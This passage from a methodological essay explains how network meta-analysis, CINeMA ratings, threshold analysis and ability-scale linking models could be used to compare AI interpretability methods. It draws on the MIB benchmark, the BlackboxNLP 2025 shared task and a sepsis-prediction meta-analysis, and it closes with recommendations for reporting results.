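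To rate bias within studies, the tool calculates what percentage each study contributes to each estimate. A study contributes more if it is precise and if few steps separate it from the comparison being estimated. In one of their examples, on heart tests, a study of 400 patients influences an estimate more than a study of 1,392 because the smaller study is one step closer. For that estimate, studies at low risk of bias contribute 44%, those at moderate risk 32% and those at high risk 24%. Scoring these as −1, 0 and 1 gives an average of −0.20, which they rate as "some concerns". In an interpretability network, the same calculation could show how much of an estimate comes from studies that a method's inventors ran.

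To rate imprecision and heterogeneity, the reviewer first decides which differences are too small to matter. In the invented example of the probe, the difference-in-means vector and the SAE latent, suppose that differences below 0.01 AUROC don't matter. With a tau of 0.03, the ratings are as follows.

| Comparison | 95% confidence interval | 95% prediction interval | Imprecision | Heterogeneity |
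|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vector against probe | −0.118 to −0.005 | −0.143 to 0.020 | No concerns | Major concerns |
| Latent against probe | −0.134 to −0.017 | −0.159 to 0.008 | No concerns | Some concerns |
| Latent against vector | −0.077 to 0.049 | −0.100 to 0.072 | Major concerns | No concerns |

The first confidence interval lies wholly on one side of zero, so the average result is clear. But its prediction interval implies that the vector could outperform by more than 0.01 in a new setup, so the tool gives heterogeneity a rating of "major concerns". In the last row, the confidence interval already includes important differences in both directions. Heterogeneity can't make that conclusion less clear, so the tool doesn't count it again.

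The rule for incoherence is less suitable for small networks. The default rating is "no concerns" if a test comparing direct and indirect evidence gives a p-value above 0.10. The three laboratories in the example disagree by 0.08 AUROC, but with a tau of 0.03 the p-value is 0.22, so they would be rated "no concerns". A network with no loops gets "major concerns". Adding one loop whose test has too little power to detect incoherence could therefore move the rating from worst to best. Nikolakopoulou and colleagues allow reviewers to override the rule case by case, and reviewers of interpretability methods should probably do so.

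A reviewer can then summarise the ratings by starting at "high" confidence and going down one level for each rating of "some concerns" and two for each rating of "major concerns", without counting related problems twice. Heterogeneity alone would lower confidence in the comparison between the vector and the probe to "low". Reporting bias would probably lower it further, since a few positive early findings are grounds for suspecting such bias under the tool's criteria.

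### How far a result must move

A low rating shows that an estimate is unreliable, but not whether a better estimate would change anyone's choice. Threshold analysis addresses the choice directly. Phillippo, Dias and colleagues (2017), in *Sensitivity of treatment recommendations to bias in network meta‐analysis*, calculate how far each result in the network would have to move before a different treatment came out best. The required change $u$ in one result is

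$$u = \frac{\hat d_{\text{best}} - \hat d_{\text{rival}}}{H_{\text{rival}} - H_{\text{best}}},$$

where the top is the current lead of the best method over a rival. On the bottom, $H$ is how far a method's estimate moves when that one result moves by one unit. The calculation is repeated for every rival, and the smallest change in each direction is the threshold. It treats tau as fixed, so the analyst should repeat it with other values.

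For the three laboratories, again with a tau of 0.03, the thresholds are:

| Result | Reported lead | Change that would cost the probe first place | Change that would put the latent ahead of the vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vector against probe | −0.04 | +0.084 | −0.033 |
| Latent against probe | −0.10 | +0.109 | +0.033 |
| Latent against vector | 0.02 | −0.230 or +0.245 | +0.025 |

The probe's first place looks safe. The vector would catch up only if the first laboratory had understated its score relative to the probe by 0.084, and laboratories that favour a new method usually err in the other direction. The order of the vector and the latent could change more easily. If poor tuning lowered the first laboratory's probe score by 0.04, as in the example of weak baselines, correcting the error would move that laboratory's result past the threshold of −0.033 and put the latent ahead. If the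 second laboratory made the same mistake, the two errors would cancel.

The same thresholds can show whether random error could change the recommendation. *Using threshold analysis to assess the robustness of public health intervention recommendations* advises comparing each result's confidence interval with the range in which the recommendation stays the same. The latent would overtake the vector if the third laboratory's result rose above 0.045, and that result's confidence interval extends to 0.079, so chance alone could have decided their order.

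Threshold analysis can disagree with ratings of the evidence. Caldwell, Ades and colleagues (2016), in *A threshold analysis assessed the credibility of conclusions from network meta-analysis*, applied it to two networks that other researchers had rated with GRADE, the standard scheme for medical evidence. In a network of weight-loss diets, low-fat diets ranked first and low-carbohydrate diets a close second. For three of the ten direct comparisons, a bias of 1 kg or less could change that order. Yet one comparison rated "low" would have needed a bias of 4.5 kg to change it. In a network of osteoporosis drugs, plausible bias in six of 16 comparisons could have changed the recommendation. Caldwell and colleagues found no relation between the ratings and the thresholds in either network.

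Nikolakopoulou and colleagues fairly object that threshold analysis addresses bias but not heterogeneity, indirectness or incoherence. But biased baselines are probably the largest danger in the interpretability literature, and users still have to choose a method. Ades and colleagues advise anyone making recommendations to use threshold analysis where possible, with CINeMA as an alternative in clinical studies. For interpretability, it makes sense to calculate the thresholds first, then use CINeMA's ratings to explain why a choice is fragile.

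### A precedent from sepsis prediction

The nearest thing to an NMA of interpretability methods is one that compared machine learning algorithms instead of drugs. *Early detection of sepsis using machine learning algorithms* (Yadgarov, Landoni and colleagues, 2024) pools 73 studies, covering 457,932 patients with sepsis and 256 models that predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, in adult hospital patients. The nodes were types of algorithm, including neural networks, decision trees, support vector machines and logistic regression, plus one node for the scoring systems doctors already use. The outcome was the AUROC.

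The algorithms had an average AUROC of 0.825 across the studies, while the traditional scores averaged between 0.61 and 0.72. These averages come from an ordinary meta-analysis of single arms, in which heterogeneity accounted for more than 95% of the variation. The NMA used only differences between arms of the same study. In it, every type of algorithm beat the traditional scores, and neural networks and decision trees came out highest, with neither clearly ahead. Using CINeMA, the researchers rated the evidence for the algorithms' advantage over the traditional scores as "low".

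The network passes the test of joint randomizability, because a researcher can run every algorithm on the same patients' records. It also uses a common metric. But several of its other assumptions are hard to accept:

- When a study tried several models of one type, Yadgarov and colleagues kept only the highest AUROC, which favours the types that a study's authors worked on hardest.
- They estimated some missing standard deviations with a regression model, so the third check was only partly met.
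- More than half of the studies used public datasets, such as the MIMIC records of intensive care. Studies that share patients don't provide independent evidence.
- Prediction windows ranged from zero hours to seven days, and only 57.5% of the studies used the current definition of sepsis.

The last point matters only if these features change the gap between algorithms. The researchers found that AUROC was lower with longer windows and with public data, but their analysis of score levels can't show whether a longer window lowers AUROC more for logistic regression than for a neural network, and transitivity depends on that difference.

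The article's check of heterogeneity also seems to mix up units. It reports a between-study variance, $\tau^2$, of 0.095 and calls it insignificant because an important difference in AUROC is 0.1. But a variance is in squared units, so if $\tau^2$ is 0.095, $\tau$ is 0.31. A prediction interval would then extend about 0.6 either side of each estimate, which is more than the difference between guessing and a perfect score. If 0.095 is really $\tau$, the interval would still extend 0.19 either side. The article also reports no comparison of direct with indirect estimates, although CINeMA rates incoherence between the two.

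The broad finding that machine learning predicts sepsis better than the traditional scores may well hold despite these problems, because the gap is large. The ranking of the algorithms is much less certain. An interpretability NMA would face the same difficulties with far fewer studies, and the most interesting differences between interpretability methods are usually small.

### Linking benchmarks through an ability scale

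Researchers who compare general AI models have another way to use scattered scores. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, place models and benchmarks on one scale, so that they can compare two models that never took the same test. They assume that the score of model $m$ on benchmark $b$ is

$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}},$$

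where $C_m$ is the model's capability, $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty, and the slope $\alpha_b$ sets how sharply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. The scale has no natural zero or unit, so they set the difficulty of WinoGrande, an easy language test, to 0 and its slope to 1.

They estimated capabilities of 1.60 for GPT-4 and 2.65 for GPT-5, two older models. From these, the formula predicts WinoGrande scores of 83% and 93%. On an invented benchmark with a difficulty of 2.5 and a slope of 3, it predicts 6% and 61%. Both an easy benchmark and a hard one can therefore give information about the same gap in capability.

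Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. They dropped models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks. The formula accounted for an average of 71% of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 25 results, and 81% on those with more than 40. As an outside check, they compared capability with the length of the tasks a model can complete, measured in human working time. Capability predicted the logarithm of that length with an $R^2$ of 0.85, compared with a median $R^2$ of 0.62 for single benchmarks.

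This model is closer to an NMA than it looks. If every slope were 1 and every study had its own difficulty, the log odds ratio between two models in a study would be $C_m - C_n$, which is what an NMA on that scale estimates. Unlike an NMA, the Rosetta model gives a benchmark the same difficulty in every study, so it can compare scores from different papers that used the same benchmark. An NMA does not make such comparisons, because the papers may have used the benchmark differently.

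Scores often depend on the evaluation setup. The LLaMA 65B model has reported scores of both 63.7 and 48.8 on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, because the evaluations used different software (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026, *Every Eval Ever*, a project that collects evaluation results). Interpretability has the same problem, since Arad and colleagues' unfiltered SAE steering scored far higher than AxBench's on the same benchmark. A linking model would treat such a gap as noise, and if one group of methods always ran with the more generous setup, the model would overestimate those methods' ability.

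### What happens to averages over sparse tables

The argument for a linking model is strongest when the alternative is a simple average, which many leaderboards use. Kang (2026), in *The Scaling Law of Evaluation Failure*, simulated tables of scores in which each system had taken only some of the tests, and compared ranking the systems by average score with ranking them by item response theory. Item response theory is the statistical model of ability and difficulty behind many school exams, and it has the same form as the Rosetta equation.

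| Simulated setting | Share of table filled | Gap between easiest and hardest test | Rank correlation with truth, averages | Rank correlation with truth, ability model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language tasks | 100% | 1.61 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Drug trials | 65% | 2.50 | 0.922 | 0.996 |
| Self-driving cars | 60% | 2.50 | 0.916 | 1.000 |
| Security products | 67% | 3.50 | 0.809 | 1.000 |

Averaging misranks some drugs because the gaps in the table aren't random. In the drug simulation, the drug that was truly ninth of ten appeared only in hospitals with mild cases, so it ranked sixth by average score. The ability model corrects for this, and its correlation stayed at 0.993 or above in all 150 further combinations of sparsity and difficulty that Kang tried.

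However, Kang generated the data from the same model the analysis then fitted, with hundreds of trials in each filled cell. The simulation therefore shows what the ability model can do when its assumptions are true but, as Kang acknowledges, not that they are true of any real benchmark. An NMA that treated each hospital as a study would also avoid the mistake about the mediocre drug, because it would compare that drug only with others in the same hospitals.

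### Why one scale suits interpretability methods less well

A single number doesn't fully capture the ability of general models either, as Ho and colleagues say. Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involves images, while some Gemini models did the reverse. But a single number is a useful approximation, because more and better training tends to improve a model's results on most tests at once.

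Interpretability methods have no obvious counterpart to this general improvement. Choosing SAE latents with labels improved detection but not steering in AxBench, and Expected Gradients did well on faithfulness but came last for complexity in LATEC. If a linking model combined these scores, each method's position would depend mostly on which kinds of test its authors had run.

Restricting the scale to one question, such as steering, would remove some of this problem, but results would still depend on the model under study. In AxBench, the larger Gemma model was an easier test for prompting but not for the fine-tuning methods, and a single difficulty for each test can't represent that. Adding more dimensions of ability could, but each needs more data, and few interpretability methods have scores on even four benchmarks.

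### MIB as a common experiment

A common experiment avoids most of these assumptions because it tests every method on the same models and examples. It can also be more precise. If a laboratory compared the vector and the latent on eight language models, with a standard error of 0.015 on each model and a tau of 0.03, the average difference would have a standard error of 0.012, compared with 0.032 from the three-laboratory network.

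The MIB benchmark is the fullest attempt at this for methods that look inside language models. Mueller and colleagues chose two tasks that researchers had studied heavily and two that they had not, to see whether earlier progress carried over. The circuit track covers these combinations:

| Task | Example | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | Complete the Mary-and-John sentence | GPT-2 Small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B, Llama-3.1 8B |
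| Arithmetic | "What is the sum of 13 and 25?" | Llama |
| Simple multiple choice | Pick the colour of a box that the question has just described | Qwen, Gemma, Llama |
| School science, easy | Four-choice question | Gemma, Llama |
| School science, hard | Four-choice question | Llama |

The small model with a known circuit provides a separate check. Mueller and colleagues left out pairs of models and tasks where the model can't do the task or splits numbers into single digits. Each task has public training, validation and test examples, and a private test set that researchers can use only by submitting circuits to a leaderboard. Every example comes with fixed altered versions, so researchers can't gain an advantage by choosing convenient ones.

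MIB gives two scores to a circuit method. The first is the area under the faithfulness curve, which rewards finding components that help the model. The second is the area between that curve and 1,

$$\text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\,dk,$$

where $C_k$ is the circuit that keeps a fraction $k$ of the connections. It rewards circuits that behave like the whole model, including its mistakes, and 0 is the best score.

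The best method overall was a version of edge attribution patching that averages gradients over several steps between the altered and original inputs. On the Mary-and-John task with Gemma, it had a CMD of 0.04, compared with 0.06 for the plain version and 0.69 for random circuits. Methods that selected whole components had CMDs of 0.26 or more, which was worse than methods that selected single connections.

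Testing each connection exactly did not always beat the gradient approximations. The exact test had a CMD of 0.02 on GPT-2 but 0.49 on Qwen. Mueller and colleagues suggest this may be because the test is slow, so they ran it on fewer examples. It also measures each connection alone, which may not predict what happens when many are removed together.

The second track tests whether a method can locate a concept that the model uses. For instance, when a model adds 17 and 25, its activations may represent the carried 1. If researchers find that representation and replace it with the one from 30 + 47, where the carry is 0, the model should answer 32 instead of 42. The score is the percentage of such swaps that have the predicted effect. The table below covers only Llama and shows the average score over layers, with the best layer's score in brackets. The last two rows come from the later competition.

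| Method | Continent of a city | Position of the right answer | Carried 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distributed alignment search | 75 (83) | 77 (91) | 54 (65) |
| Selected neurons | 68 (80) | 66 (73) | 47 (58) |
| Selected SAE latents | 64 (72) | 58 (65) | 38 (55) |
| All activations | 53 (62) | 46 (68) | 35 (45) |
| Alignment search with a simple non-linear step | 84 (89) | – | 53 (65) |
| Alignment search with a small neural network | 83 (89) | 81 (94) | – |

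Distributed alignment search learns its directions from labelled swaps, whereas an SAE learns its latents without labels and uses the labels only to select among them. The comparison is fair for someone who has labels, but it provides little evidence about how useful SAEs are to someone who doesn't. No method found a convincing representation of the carried 1, and Mueller and colleagues raise the possibility that the models don't have one.

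### The competition and what it left open

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* reports on ten methods submitted by four teams, eight for circuits and two for concepts. One team combined the scores of several existing circuit methods. Another resampled the training data, discarded connections whose effect kept changing sign, and chose from the rest with an optimisation program. A third scored whole paths through the network instead of single connections.

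The table shows results for each team's best method and the strongest MIB baseline on the Mary-and-John task. A higher area under the curve is better, and it can exceed 1 because a circuit may favor the right answer more strongly than the full model does.

| Method | CMD, GPT-2 | CMD, Qwen | Area, GPT-2 | Area, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIB baseline | 0.03 | 0.02 | 1.85 | 1.63 |
| Combined scores | 0.03 | 0.02 | 2.43 | 1.88 |
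| Stable connections | 0.02 | 0.01 | 1.89 | 1.71 |
| Whole paths | 0.02 | 0.57 | 2.24 | 0.35 |

The organisers concluded that no method was the clear winner, because the best one depended on the metric. Results also depended on the model. In the last row, scoring whole paths worked very well on GPT-2 but badly on Qwen, so a paper that tested only GPT-2 would have given a misleading impression of the method.

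The common experiment also produced a sparse table. Of the 11 combinations of task and model, the method that combined scores has results for three and the stable-connections method has results for nine. Their average CMDs are 0.03 and 0.08, but on the three combinations they share, the averages are 0.030 and 0.037. Most of the gap came from one hard combination, multiple choice on Llama, where the stable-connections method scored 0.45 and which the other team had not tried. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* cautions that missing cells may reflect a shortage of memory or time before the deadline, not a flaw in a method. The organisers did not measure running time, so it is unknown how much computation the improvements required. The tables also lack standard errors, so differences of 0.01 may be noise.

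A shared metric can still be the wrong one. MIB scores circuits by replacing activations with values from altered inputs, and methods that use the same replacement during their search did best, as Mueller and colleagues expected. On the model with a known circuit, plain attribution patching did better with average values than with altered inputs (an AUROC of 0.78 against 0.73). The exact test scored 0.28, worse than random circuits at 0.44. This is only one small artificial model, so it can't overturn the main ranking, but it shows that a method can score well on faithfulness without finding the right circuit.

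The concept track has a similar problem. The two new methods beat ordinary alignment search on several tasks, but a sufficiently flexible non-linear method can find almost any concept, including one the model doesn't use. The organisers ask for more controls before anyone treats the gain as real. In an NMA, MIB would still count as a single study with many arms. It compares its methods better than any chain of papers could, but other benchmarks are needed to learn how much the results vary.

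### Pooling raw scores

If researchers release the score for every example, a reviewer can sometimes get much of the benefit of a common experiment without running one. Suppose one laboratory releases scores for a probe and a vector on 1,000 public texts, and another releases scores for its own probe and a latent on the same texts. The reviewer can then compare the vector with the latent text by text, and calculate the correlations that papers leave out. The reviewer can also use the two probes as a control, because the setups are probably similar if the probes classify nearly all the texts alike, and any larger disagreement shows a difference that average scores might have hidden.

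Raw scores also let the reviewer apply one metric to every study, drop faulty examples, and test whether a method's lead depends on the kind of text. LATEC's released scores already allow some of this for saliency maps. But pooling can't show how a method performs in a setup that nobody tested. If every SAE result comes from Gemma-2, more Gemma-2 scores won't show how SAEs perform on Llama.

*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that such releases should be the default for AI evaluation generally. It presents OpenEval, a collection of more than 10.7 million responses to over 160,000 test items from 444 models, all in one format. Each dataset covers only 11 to 252 of these models, so the collection has gaps. The paper notes that published items may leak into training data and that preparing the files takes effort, but it considers both problems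 manageable. For a benchmark with a private test set, such as MIB, a compromise would be to release scores under anonymous item numbers and keep the items secret.

Batzner and colleagues collect results from papers, leaderboards and evaluation software in a related project. By May 2026 it covered 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks, with results originally in 31 formats. Each record includes who ran the evaluation, the settings used and whether higher scores are better, and it can link to a file of individual responses. They accept incomplete records but mark unknown settings as missing instead of assuming a default. When two sources conflict, they keep both.

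Interpretability papers could use the same format with a few additions. To make a new study easy to link to others, its authors should report:

- who ran each arm, and whether they invented the method
- the model, layer and dataset versions, and how they chose the concepts or examples
- at least one baseline that other studies use, run afresh in the same setup
- the settings they tried for every arm, including the baseline, and the data they used to choose among them
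- the exact metric, its range and direction, and any software, ablation or judge it relies on
- every arm's score on every dataset, including the unfavourable ones
- the number of training seeds and evaluation seeds, with the spread for each
- a file of scores for individual examples, with identifiers that match the public dataset
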